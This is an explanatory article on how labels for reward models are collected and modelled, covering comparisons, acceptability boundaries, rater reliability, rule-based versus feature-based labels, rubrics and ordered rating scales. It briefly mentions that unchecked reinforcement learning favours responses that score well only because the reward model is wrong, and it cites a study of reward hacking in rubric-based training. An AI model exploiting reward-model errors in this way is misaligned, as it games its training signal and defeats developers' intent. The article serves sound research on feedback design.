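# Collecting normative labels for reward models: ratings, comparisons and boundary judgements

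## What is a boundary judgement, and why does a reward model need one?

Developers train chatbots and other AI systems partly on people's judgements of what those systems write. A person reads one or more responses and records a verdict. The developers use many such verdicts to train a second model, the reward model, which can score any response. They then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

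A rater is the person who judges a response, and a label is the recorded judgement. Labels can be descriptive, such as whether the response mentions a dose, or normative, such as whether it is acceptable or breaks a rule. A boundary judgement is a normative label that records whether a response is acceptable or unacceptable, or where the line between the two is. Reward models mostly learn from raters' choices of the better of two responses, and a developer can collect many of these choices without learning whether either response was acceptable.

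### From a label to a reward

A language model writes one or more responses, y, to a prompt, x, such as a user's question, and a rater labels them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), treats each label as a noisy sign of a latent score, r(x, y), which is the value of response y as an answer to prompt x. Nobody observes this score directly. The rater gives a label such as "acceptable" or "the second one" rather than a score, and a statistical model estimates the scores that would best explain many such labels.

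Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. A user asked who the president of South Africa is. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political offices change hands. The rater preferred the second answer, and the label records only that preference. The label could have been the same if both answers had named the right person and the first had merely been curt.

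To build a reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a small component that outputs a single number. They then train the model to fit the labels. For a pairwise comparison, a choice of the better of two responses to the same prompt, training pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's. For a label on a single response, such as "correct" or "incorrect", training pushes a predicted probability towards 1 or 0. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that shares its title with the survey, calls a model trained on single-response labels an outcome reward model and points out that it needs no paired responses.

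Developers can use the finished reward model in two ways. In best-of-N selection the language model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest score, with no further training. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model itself, so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Developers add a penalty for straying from the starting model, since the reward model is imperfect and unchecked training would favour responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. For a penalty of strength τ, Liu and colleagues give the ideal end point as a formula:

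p_new(y | x) = p_old(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / τ) / Z(x)

Here p_old is the probability of the response under the starting model, and Z(x) is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows with its score.

### Four responses about a painkiller

Suppose a user asks whether a common painkiller is safe to take with alcohol, and the language model writes four responses. This example and its numbers are invented.

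| Response | Content | Latent score | Side of the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Explains the risk and who should take care, and suggests asking a pharmacist | 1.5 | Acceptable |
| B | Gives the correct warning in one line | 0.5 | Acceptable |
| C | Leaves out the warning about heavy drinking | −0.5 | Unacceptable |
| D | Calls any amount of alcohol harmless | −2.0 | Unacceptable |

The boundary is the value of the latent score at which a response passes from unacceptable to acceptable, and here it sits at 0.

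The boundary need not be 0 for every prompt. If b(x) is the boundary for prompt x, a response y is acceptable when r(x, y) is at least b(x). An acceptable answer about which wine goes with fish can presumably be much vaguer than one about medicines. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes a starker case, in which the standard for an attempted answer depends on the documents supplied with the question. The project ranks answers to legal questions by a fixed rule. An attempt ranks above an abstention if the documents are enough to answer the question, and below it otherwise, however well written the attempt is.

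### "Better than" and "good enough"

Suppose the language model writes only C and D. A rater who compares them picks C. Best-of-N selection also returns C, so the user gets an answer without the warning that mattered, even though the rater labelled the pair correctly. Lambert notes more generally that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternatives shown, and that every answer in the comparison may be wrong.

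Comparisons don't locate a boundary, but that doesn't make them the wrong data for training. Selection and reinforcement learning both run without one, because neither depends on where the zero of the scale lies. If we add 10 to all four scores, best-of-N picks the same response as before. In the reinforcement learning formula, the extra factor exp(10/τ) appears in both the numerator and Z(x), so it cancels.

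Knowing the scores only up to an unknown constant becomes a problem when a system can do something other than send its best candidate, such as refuse. For the painkiller question, a sensible rule would be to send the highest-scoring response if it reaches the boundary and otherwise decline. If C and D are the only candidates, the system declines. But a developer who doesn't know the constant cannot apply this rule, because they can't tell a score of −0.5 from one of 9.5.

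(One way round this is to make refusal a candidate and let it compete. The legal project does so, and a label that ranks an abstention above C comes close to being a boundary judgement; the general device, an answer that lets the rater reject every response shown, goes by the name of an outside option. The information arrives only through pairs with an abstention in them, though. Two attempts at an unanswerable question tie under the project's rule, and the rule discards ties. Across all its questions, 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons survived.)

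To decide when to hand the conversation to a person, such as a pharmacist, the system needs both the boundary and a rough estimate of the reward model's error. If the scores are typically off by about 1, B and C could each fall on either side of the boundary, so those are the responses a pharmacist should review. D is far enough below the boundary for the system to block it without review. If the system instead escalated whichever response scored lowest, it would send D to the pharmacist and let C through.

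Safety limits are the third case, and here the formula can be used to calculate how often users get an unacceptable response. Suppose the starting model writes each of the four responses equally often, and set τ to 1. After training, A appears 65% of the time, B 24%, C 9% and D 2%, so the share of users who get an unacceptable response (C or D) falls from 50% to about 11%. Halving τ brings this below 2%, but the developer must then trust an imperfect reward model further from the starting point. The developer can judge whether 2% is low enough only because the line between acceptable and unacceptable is known to run between B and C. If it ran between A and B, the 11% would have been 35%, even with the same scores and comparison labels. Liu and colleagues describe recent work on this sort of limit by Chittepu and colleagues, who seek probabilistic guarantees that harmful responses stay below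 a target threshold while the model remains helpful. Such a guarantee requires someone to have decided what counts as harmful.

A developer can't read the boundary off a reward model's scores if the model has learned from comparisons alone. Such a model gives each response a single number, which looks like a measurement on a fixed scale but isn't one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns that the model is "not an absolute measurement device" and recommends judging it by its accuracy on fresh pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it produces. By contrast, an outcome reward model outputs a probability, so a score of 0.5 means even odds that the answer is correct. The score has that meaning only because somebody labelled individual answers "correct" and "incorrect".

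Developers still have decent reasons for preferring comparisons. A rater who has no idea whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 may know at once which of two responses is safer. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes relative feedback as natural for people to give and easier to collect than absolute feedback, but less informative.

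Some evidence suggests that the lost information matters for ordinary training too. *AIR* (2025), a study of how to assemble comparison data, sorted pairs by the score of the better response while controlling the gap between the two, so that a 9 and a 7 could be compared with a 3 and a 1. Pairs whose better response scored 8 or more produced a stronger model than pairs whose better response scored 6 or less, by 9.35 points overall. The researchers attribute this to choices between two poor responses being mostly noise. Their scores measured general quality, so the result doesn't directly show where acceptability ends, but it is evidence against the idea that only the gap matters.

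### Who supplies the labels in 2026

Human raters are now one of several sources of training signal. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) discusses verifiable rewards and rubrics alongside human feedback. Verifiable rewards come from automatic checks, such as comparing an answer with a known solution, and suit mathematics and code. Rubrics are written scoring criteria; a language model judges the response on each criterion, and the system combines the results into one reward. Language models also replace human raters directly, by choosing between responses. In *Lecture 7* of the course that accompanies his textbook, Lambert says this direct replacement has become the default. Cost is an obvious reason, since he estimates that one piece of human preference data costs $1 to $10 or more and the AI equivalent costs less than a cent.

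Developers still use human labels. Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, although nobody outside them knows the balance of human and AI labels in the latest models. Anthropic says in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it engages paid workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Automatic checks can't replace this work because they apply only where a program can verify the output. Liu and colleagues note that such checks don't directly encode goals such as safety or tone, and they call verifiable rewards "complementary" to human feedback.

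Rubrics come closest to a written boundary. In Lambert's example, a prompt asks a museum curator for five obscure artefacts, and the rubric separates "hard rules" that a response must pass (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period) from softer principles such as engaging language. A hard rule is a boundary judgement made in advance. Whether it remains a boundary in the reward depends on how the system combines the criteria. If the system adds up the scores for each criterion, sufficiently engaging language can make up for a missing artefact.

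### Four tests of a usable boundary judgement

Whether a developer can use raters' answers to "Is this acceptable?" to set b(x) depends on four tests.

1. The judgement fixes where the boundary lies. "B is acceptable" and "C is unacceptable" together place it between −0.5 and 0.5. "A is acceptable" and "D is unacceptable" are just as true and leave it anywhere between −2.0 and 1.5. "B is better than C" doesn't place it at all.
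2. The same rater would repeat it. If a rater accepts B on Monday and rejects it on Friday, with nothing new learned in between, neither label is worth much by itself.
3. It means the same from different raters. A nurse may reject B because one line is too little for a patient, while an office worker accepts it. Each may be entirely consistent. They are using "acceptable" for different standards, and an average of their labels may describe a standard that neither of them holds.
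4. It records the judgement that the developer meant to collect. If the question is about safety and the rater answers according to style, the label is an answer to some other question.

The second test concerns reliability, the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same label. The fourth concerns validity, the degree to which a label records the judgement it is meant to record. The third concerns partly both, and is easy to miss because disagreement between raters looks like unreliability even when each rater is consistent. Liu and colleagues list expertise, attention, values and consistency among the ways in which raters differ. A lapse of attention can make a rater fail the second test, but raters with different values may all pass it and still disagree, and asking them again will not remove that disagreement.

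Reliable labels can be invalid. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives two common causes: a rater prefers a longer response because it appears more helpful, or rewards confidence in a wrong answer. A rater who always rejects B because it is short gives perfectly repeatable labels that put the boundary between A and B, but those labels have nothing to do with whether the user is safe. More labels from this rater would only make the developer more confident in the wrong boundary. Lambert repeats a rule of thumb from the early debates about AI raters, that human preference data is noisy but has little bias and AI preference data is the reverse. He calls it colloquial, and it seems to understate human bias, given how often people reward length. If it is roughly right, though, an AI rater may easily pass the second test and still fail the fourth.

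## Does it matter whether raters report features, preferences or rule violations?

Response C, the earlier answer about painkillers and alcohol, leaves out the warning about heavy drinking. A developer who wants a label for this response can ask a rater at least four different questions.

| Question | Likely answer | What the label leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does C warn heavy drinkers? | No | Whether the omission is bad enough to reject C |
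| Do you prefer C or D? | C | Whether either response is acceptable |
| Does C break the rule that answers about medicines must include important warnings? | Yes, if the rater counts this warning as important | Whether the rule is a good one, and whether C breaks another |
| Would most people find C acceptable? | Depends on what the rater expects of others | What the rater thinks |

Raters produce a descriptive label when they report whether a feature is present, and a normative one when they report whether a rule was violated. When they state a preference, they evaluate the outputs without judging whether either is acceptable. When they report what most people would judge acceptable, they give a verdict that may not be their own.

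Developers have reason to infer rule violations from feature labels, because features seem more objective and datasets of feature labels often exist already. If a rule bans every painkiller answer that lacks the warning, a program can mark each answer labelled "no warning" as a violation without asking a rater. This only works if raters would have reached the same verdicts.

### Judging features and judging violations

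Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Judging facts, judging norms*. They invented four codes like those a school, a landlord or a web forum might have. Each code lists three features, and anything with at least one of them breaks the code.

| Code | Features that break it | Average excess of violations when raters judged features only |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 points |
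| Comments | Negative remarks about race, religion and the like; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |
| Meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Pets | Large; badly groomed; looks aggressive | 15 to 20 points |

For each code, the researchers gathered 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 raters judged each one under each condition. In the descriptive condition, raters said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the code. The researchers then applied the code, counting a single "yes" as a violation. In the normative condition, raters read the code, said whether the dog, meal, outfit or comment broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their verdict. No rater worked under both conditions for the same code. Logically, the two conditions should produce the same judgements, because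 each code consists only of the three features.

Yet the descriptive condition produced more violations under all four codes. The last column of the table gives the average difference in the share of raters whose answers amounted to a violation. The average size of the difference, ignoring direction, is about 10 points for clothing and comments and 20 for meals and pets, so some objects must have had fewer violations in the descriptive condition.

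Balagopalan and colleagues also tested each object separately. The two conditions differed significantly for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. The result for comments is weak evidence by itself, because a test at the 5% level can flag up to 5% of objects by chance. The evidence for comments is the consistent direction of the average. The result for meals is harder to attribute to chance. With 20 raters in each condition, a middling object needs a gap of roughly 30 points to reach significance, so the test will often have missed smaller gaps.

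The differences mostly grew where raters disagreed. The researchers called an object contentious if at least 20% of its descriptive labels went against the majority, and among contentious meals the share with significantly different verdicts rose to 63%. Obvious cases, such as a man in a suit, can be classified without a rule. The contentious cases determine where a boundary goes, so a developer who uses feature labels to place one is relying on them where they are least trustworthy.

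For 11 of the 12 features, raters who knew the code were also less likely to report that the feature was there. This is evidence against the idea that they saw the same large dog as the other raters and chose to excuse it, because they reported that the dog wasn't large.

The gap might arise because the raters who had the rules also had more information. "High skin exposure" may mean one thing at an office and another on a beach, and only the raters with the dress code knew that it was about an office or school. The researchers therefore ran a third condition, which asked about features but also described the setting, such as clothes that "could be worn in an office or school setting" or dogs that wouldn't be out of place in small indoor spaces. The gap remained, and for meals and pets the added context did not significantly change the descriptive labels. For comments, the context widened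 the gap, raising the share with significantly different verdicts from about 4% to 10%. Asking about compliance instead of violation made no significant difference, nor did asking for the verdict before or after the features.

### The benefit of the doubt

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that raters weigh mistakes differently in the two conditions. A rater who wrongly says that a dog breaks the building's code may harm its owner, whereas wrongly calling the dog large is just an inaccurate description.

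A little decision theory shows how this would move the boundary. Suppose a rater thinks there is a probability p that the dog counts as large. Let a be the cost of a wrongful accusation and m the cost of a missed violation. The rater does best to report a violation when

p × m > (1 − p) × a, that is, when p > a / (a + m).

Let p be the rater's probability that a dog is large and so breaks the rule. If a wrongful accusation and a missed violation are equally bad, the rater reports a violation when p is above 0.5. If a wrongful accusation is three times as bad, p has to exceed 0.75. At 0.6, a rater who is only describing the dog then calls it large, while a rater who is judging its owner reports no violation. Dogs at 0.05 or 0.95 get the same answer either way, which fits the finding that the gap is concentrated in contentious cases. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers offer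 it as an interpretation and did not measure how bad raters considered each mistake.

If this explanation is right, the gap may not always run in the same direction. Wrongly accepting response C may put a heavy drinker at risk, while wrongly rejecting it does little harm. A rater who sees it this way has a reason to err on the side of protecting the user, and might reject more responses when asked for a verdict than would be rejected by counting missing warnings. A developer therefore can't safely correct for the gap by relaxing feature labels by a fixed ten or twenty points.

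One could also question whether the lenient verdict is the correct one. Balagopalan and colleagues treat it as the target because they study systems that automate human judgement, and they leave open whether people ought to settle the facts first. A developer with a bright-line rule may well want the stricter labels, but choosing them means departing from what raters would say, so the choice should be deliberate.

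### What happened to the trained models

Later in the study, the researchers trained classifiers on the two sets of labels, using ResNet-50, a standard image model, for the photographs and ALBERT, a small language model, for the comments. They tested every classifier against normative labels for objects it had not seen. The classifiers trained on descriptive labels were less accurate, and more of their errors were false alarms. On average, the loss of accuracy was as large as that from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the data.

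For comments, the researchers also compared the effects of better labels and a better model. Starting from ALBERT trained on descriptive labels, switching only the model to the larger BERT raised accuracy by 2.12%, while switching only the labels to normative ones raised it by 5.54%. These numbers are uncertain because the comment classifiers' accuracy varied a good deal between runs, and which of BERT and ALBERT did better changed with the random starting point.

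These models were classifiers, not reward models. They sorted photographs and short comments into "violation" and "no violation" rather than scoring a language model's responses to a prompt. They didn't learn from pairwise comparisons, and nobody used their output to train another system. The raters were all Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in the United States or Canada. The researchers also picked objects in which at least one feature could arguably be present, so the labels would probably differ less often on ordinary material.

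The consequences for a reward model would depend on whether the gap between feature labels and verdicts is the same for every response. If asking for a verdict only raises the probability threshold at which raters report a violation, say from 0.5 to 0.75 for every response, a reward model trained on feature labels could still rank responses correctly, and best-of-N selection would return the same response. Only the boundary would be in the wrong place, which matters for refusals and safety limits. If the gap is larger for some kinds of response than for others, the ranking will be wrong too. The large difference between codes, for example between those for pets and comments, makes an uneven gap hard to rule out.

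### Whose standard?

Asking raters about rules still leaves open whose standard they should apply. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish guidelines that invite the rater's own view from guidelines that impose one standard on everybody. Inviting raters' own views suits a survey of beliefs, while a single standard suits a company that wants a model to apply its content policy. The researchers complain that most datasets aren't deliberately designed for either purpose, so their labels record neither a diversity of beliefs nor a consistent policy.

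(The vocabulary is a trap. Röttger and colleagues call the guidelines that invite the rater's own view "descriptive", because the resulting data describe what people believe. A label such as "I personally find this hateful" is descriptive in their sense and contains a verdict all the same. Balagopalan and colleagues, for their part, count both kinds of guideline as descriptive, since the rater decides whether a post is hateful and nobody asks whether it breaks a policy.)

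To show how much the choice matters, Röttger and colleagues randomly split 60 raters into three groups of 20 and asked every group to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" using detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition to guide them.

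| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Imposed standard, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Imposed standard, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance. It equals (P − E) / (1 − E), where P is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0.20 means that the observed agreement of 73.9% is only slightly higher than the 67% or so that chance alone would have produced.

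The group with the short definition was asked the impersonal question, but its members agreed with each other no more than the people who gave their personal feelings. The posts that divided them didn't differ systematically from the ones that divided the personal-view group either, which suggests that they fell back on their own opinions. So asking "does this meet the criteria" isn't enough to create a common standard, but detailed criteria do create one, at least for hate speech in tweets and among 20 people.

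Guidelines move the hard decision from the raters to whoever writes them, and raters could reach 93.7% agreement by faithfully applying a bad policy. Röttger and colleagues consider it an advantage that outsiders can read a written standard and object to it. They also point out that disagreement becomes useful under an imposed standard, because it means that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap. When a developer has asked for personal views, two conflicting labels may reflect an error or two honest opinions, and the developer can't tell which from the data.

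To find a gap in the guidelines, a developer needs to know which guideline each rater applied. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) observes that ordinary labelling loses this information because raters record only the label, and proposes that they record the guideline as well. A developer who later changes a rule about warnings could then relabel only the responses that raters had labelled using that rule.

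### Handing the rater a rule

A more recent test is closer to reward-model data because it used responses written by a language model. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BABELSAFE*, extracted safety rules from AI regulations in 13 language settings and built a benchmark of requests and responses around them. Five language models saw each item together with its rule and labelled it "safe" or "unsafe". The researchers kept only the items on which at least four models agreed.

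They then checked a sample with human raters. Each rater saw an item, its risk category and the rule, and answered whether the item broke that rule. In every language setting, ten people judged each of 80 items. Individual raters matched the models' label 81.6% of the time overall. They matched it most often on simple requests (88.1%) and least often on responses (72.6%), which the researchers had written to be borderline.

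Majority voting among the ten raters raised the match for responses to 82.7%, with ties counted as failures. If every response were equally hard and each rater independently differed from the models' labels 27.4% of the time, a majority of ten would match about 89% of the labels. The shortfall suggests that the mismatches are concentrated in particular responses, where many raters disagree with the models in the same way. Adding raters wouldn't resolve those mismatches. The agreement figures can't show whether the raters or the models misread the rule, because the benchmark has no independent standard of correctness.

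The 72.6% in BabelSafe isn't directly comparable with the 93.7% in the hate-speech experiment, because it measures agreement with a model-made label rather than with other raters. Still, the BabelSafe raters had a rule rather than detailed guidelines, and a rule alone may leave them in much the same position as the people given a short definition of hate speech. The 72.6% may even overstate how well the method works, because Zhao and colleagues discarded the items on which the models disagreed, which probably removed many that would have divided people.

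The instructions also told raters to answer "no" if an item followed the rule or had nothing to do with it. A "no" therefore means only that the response doesn't break that particular rule. For response C, the label "doesn't break the privacy rule" is true, but it doesn't show whether the response is acceptable for a heavy drinker. A developer who wants to label responses "acceptable" has to ask about every relevant rule or add a general question. How to collect such labels for training a reward model is a separate question.

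### Paying raters to match each other

Economists have a way to ask what most people would find acceptable without relying on raters' goodwill. Krupka and Weber (2008), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, treat a social norm as a shared view of how appropriate different actions are. They describe a situation, list the possible actions and ask people to rate how appropriate each one is. They pay people for giving the same rating as others.

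The payment changes what an honest and self-interested rater reports. Suppose a rater thinks response C is fine but expects 70% of other raters to call it unacceptable. If the method pays a bonus for matching one of them, picked at random, the rater expects "unacceptable" to earn the bonus with probability 0.7 and "acceptable" with probability 0.3, so the rater reports "unacceptable" despite thinking the response is fine. With two options, the label shows which answer the rater expects most others to give, but little about how large the rater expects that majority to be.

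Krupka and Weber tested the method on the dictator game, in which one person receives money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. Small changes to the game alter how much people give, even when the amounts at stake stay the same. They found that the elicited norms, together with an ordinary interest in money, predicted these changes across several variants. This is decent evidence of validity, because the ratings predicted behaviour rather than just more ratings. In a follow-up, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) elicited the norms separately from givers, recipients and uninvolved third parties and got much the same norms from each, so having a personal stake apparently doesn't change raters' answers much.

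One remaining weakness is that people paid to match each other may coordinate on anything conspicuous. In chatbot responses, that might be length or the presence of a disclaimer. A rater could accept a response with a disclaimer because they expect everyone else to, without thinking about safety. Fallucchi and Nosenzo (2020) introduced rival focal points of this kind and found that the method held up where people had clear expectations about what was appropriate, but was more vulnerable where consensus was weaker. This is a problem for boundary judgements, since consensus is presumably weakest near the boundary.

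The developer must also decide whom the rater should match. In *When in Rome*, Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022) applied the method to tipping and punctuality, where norms differ between countries, and varied whether people had to match someone from the same university or someone defined by place of birth. A label for "what most people accept" needs to specify which people. It also hides minority views, because raters who hold them earn more by reporting the majority view.

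None of these experiments involved a language model. The method also doesn't set a boundary by itself. Krupka and Weber stress that a norm often involves varying degrees of appropriateness across actions rather than one permitted action, so someone still has to decide whether "somewhat inappropriate" counts as a rejection.

### Preferences set against a written policy

What people prefer can also differ from what a policy allows. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of several prompts by their own preference, without having to read the Spec. OpenAI then had a language model rank the same responses by applying the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time.

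This seems to support using preferences in place of rule judgements, but two details weaken that support. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, where policies tend to set limits. OpenAI had also previously trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences, which may have biased its reading of the Spec towards the crowd's views. OpenAI concedes that the Spec is "inherently underspecified", so a different model might have ranked the responses differently.

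OpenAI also explains why a preference can fail to reflect the reasons for a rule. Participants judged each conversation by itself. Someone may reasonably prefer the more explicit of two pieces of erotica without thinking about child safety, or the more persuasive political text without considering what happens when a campaign orders a million of them. The policy exists partly because of those considerations. Raters who overlook them aren't being careless, because they were asked only which response they prefer.

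### When does a checklist misplace the boundary?

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes how rubrics have extended reinforcement learning from mathematics and code to open-ended work such as creative writing and healthcare. A rubric splits a verdict into features and then recombines them. If people don't form verdicts that way, the resulting boundary may differ from the one they would draw.

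The most detailed recent evidence on criteria written by the public comes from the same OpenAI project. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) uses criteria that participants rated from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), including ones they wrote themselves. After cleaning, the dataset held 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated and compatible criteria per prompt. Researchers had already asked the public for principles in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), where they gathered preferences on an online deliberation platform, turned them into a written "constitution" and fine-tuned a language model to follow it.

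Hitzig and colleagues then asked 982 people to rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. Individual raters preferred the response with the higher rubric score a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The full and short rubrics ordered 75% and 76% of pairs the same way as the crowd's averaged ranking. On the original responses, the figures were only 61% and 58%, although the same participants had written the criteria after seeing those responses. The researchers warn that the two sets of responses differ too much for a direct comparison. When two scores were close, the rubric predicted preferences barely better than chance.

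So crowd-written criteria carry information about what a crowd prefers. But the study compared rubric scores only with rankings, not with verdicts of "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and one of its examples shows how much scores and verdicts can differ. A user asks for help adopting a child from Guatemala using forged documents and bribes. The short rubric has four criteria: give no instructions for the crime, explain that it is illegal and what the penalties are, don't present bribery or illegal adoption as an acceptable shortcut, and recommend an expert in Guatemalan adoption law. Two versions of GPT-5 refused, but one met all four criteria while the other scored 2 out of 4, because it was less explicit about illegality and didn't point to Guatemalan legal experts.

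A third response could explain how to forge the birth certificate but also condemn the practice, list the penalties and recommend a lawyer. It could score 3 out of 4 and beat a plain refusal. If the pass mark is low enough for the refusal to pass, this response passes too. Points from other criteria have made up for breaking a hard rule, as with the missing artefact in Lambert's museum example.

A developer could fix this by rejecting any response that fails a criterion, but would first have to pick out the hard rules. Otherwise, this rubric would lead to the refusal being rejected for not mentioning a lawyer. Even if every criterion is a true prohibition, errors accumulate. If a judge wrongly reports a breach 5% of the time on each of ten prohibitions, and the errors are independent, about 40% of acceptable responses will be rejected. The descriptive condition in Balagopalan and colleagues'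 experiment also counted a violation if any feature was reported, which may have added to the excess of violations. This can't fully explain the excess, because the individual features showed the gap too.

Weights don't help much unless they reflect how serious a breach is. In the full version of CoVal, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated at 4 on average contributes 8, while one that a single participant wrote and rated at 10, and that nobody else saw, contributes 10. Some criteria also contradict each other. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to avoid religious commentary unless the user requests it, and another is to include relevant Islamic context. A low score may then mean only that no response could have satisfied everybody.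 Hitzig and colleagues make this point too, and recommend the scores mainly for diagnosis and research.

Wording is a less obvious source of error, even when professionals write the criteria. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) re-examined the MoReBench benchmark, for which philosophers wrote 10 to 30 criteria for a good analysis of each of several hundred moral dilemmas. Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the philosophers' rubrics broke the benchmark's own requirement that criteria be general. When they rewrote these rubrics to comply, the scores of the same responses rose by 18.4 points on average. They also paired philosophers' criteria with language models' criteria that made the same moral point. The automated judge marked the philosophers' versions as met less often for the same response. The original scores were roughly 60% to 75%, so with a pass mark of 80%, rewording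 the criteria could have turned most failures into passes without changing the standards or the responses.

Even a perfectly worded checklist can omit something. Response A warns about heavy drinking and recommends asking a pharmacist, and if it also suggested a dangerous dose, it would still pass a checklist that doesn't mention doses. A checklist can also wrongly fail a response when an exception applies. Response C's omission hardly matters if the user has already said that they drink one glass of wine a month, but the response still fails the criterion "warns heavy drinkers". A rater who gives an overall verdict can take account of problems and exceptions that a checklist covers only if its author foresaw them.

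Checklists work best where a criterion is easy to verify and nothing depends on a borderline judgement, as with the rule that an answer must name exactly five artefacts. They work less well with words like "large", "important" or "respectful", whose meaning shifts with the consequences of applying them and which raters may interpret differently. Whatever labels a developer trains on, Balagopalan and colleagues propose testing the result on a sample of direct verdicts from the setting where the system will run. This safeguard takes little effort and also applies to rubrics. If raters reject a fifth of the responses that the checklist passes, the developer knows that the checklist draws the boundary in the wrong place. If the raters also recorded which rule each rejected response broke, the developer can see whether to rewrite a criterion or add one.

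## What does a single rating record?

A developer can show a rater one response and ask directly for a score instead of using a checklist. Five- and seven-point scales usually label their points with words such as "very bad" and "very good". A slider from 0 to 100 accepts any whole number. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answer allow only two scores, and the rater is usually the user who asked the question.

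All of these let a rater mark a response as bad even when the alternatives are worse. If a rater gives response C a 2 and response D a 1, the labels record that C is better and that neither is much good. Whether "not much good" means "unacceptable" depends on what the developer told the rater about the scale.

### Predicting the score

The simplest way to train a reward model on ratings is regression. The model predicts a number for each response, and training shrinks the gap between that number and the rater's score. If several raters score the same response and training penalises the squared gap, the best prediction is the average of their scores. *HelpSteer2* (2024), a public dataset for training reward models, uses this method. Its model predicts a number from 0 to 4 for each of five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness.

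*HelpSteer2* claims that scores from regression are easier to compare across prompts than scores learned from comparisons. Scores learned from comparisons include an unknown constant that can differ from prompt to prompt, so a response that scores 4 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another. A regression model has to match the raters' numbers, which removes this unknown constant, so a developer can at least try to use one pass mark for all prompts.

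This only works if raters use the scale in the same way for every prompt, and there is some reason to doubt that. *Poolwise* (2026), an evaluation of reward models across prompts, found that only 2% of the variation in *HelpSteer2*'s helpfulness ratings was between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. A single rater's reliability, measured against the others, was 0.62, so the ratings aren't just noise. But the ratings of two responses to the same prompt had a correlation of −0.08. If some prompts were harder to answer well and raters held every response to one standard, both responses to a hard prompt would tend to score low, and the correlation would be positive. Perhaps raters were partly grading each response against the other, or perhaps the prompts were about equally hard. In the original *HelpSteer* dataset, the share of variation between prompts was 24%, so that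 share depends a lot on how a dataset was put together.

Reward models trained by regression on ratings rank responses about as well as models trained on comparisons. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) tested both on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The best regression model scored 92.7, and the best model trained only on comparisons scored 93.0. A model trained by regression and then on comparisons scored 93.7. The conventional reward models in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) are trained on comparisons. That is reasonable for ranking responses, but RewardBench doesn't test whether a score of 3 means the same thing for two different prompts, or whether 3 is good enough.

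Regression also treats the steps on the scale as equal. Moving from 1 to 2 counts as much as moving from 3 to 4, even if raters reserve 1 for dangerous answers and use 2 and 3 for mediocre ones.

### Cut points

An ordered-category model drops this assumption. It treats the rating as a sign of where the latent score r falls between several cut points, which needn't be evenly spaced. For a five-point scale there are four of them, c₂ to c₅, and the model is

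P(rating at least k) = σ(r − c_k), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is 0.5. In one interpretation of the model, the rater perceives the latent score with random error and reports the category that contains the perceived value. Statisticians call this model ordered logistic regression.

Suppose the cut points are −2, −1, 0 and 1. Response B, the correct one-line warning about painkillers and alcohol, has a latent score of 0.5. Its chance of a rating of 4 or more is σ(0.5 − 0), or 0.62. Response C, which omits the warning about heavy drinking, has a latent score of −0.5, so its chance is σ(−0.5), or 0.38.

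| Response | Latent score | Chance of 3 or more | Chance of 4 or more | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 4.3 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 3.7 |
| C | −0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 3.0 |
| D | −2.0 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 1.9 |

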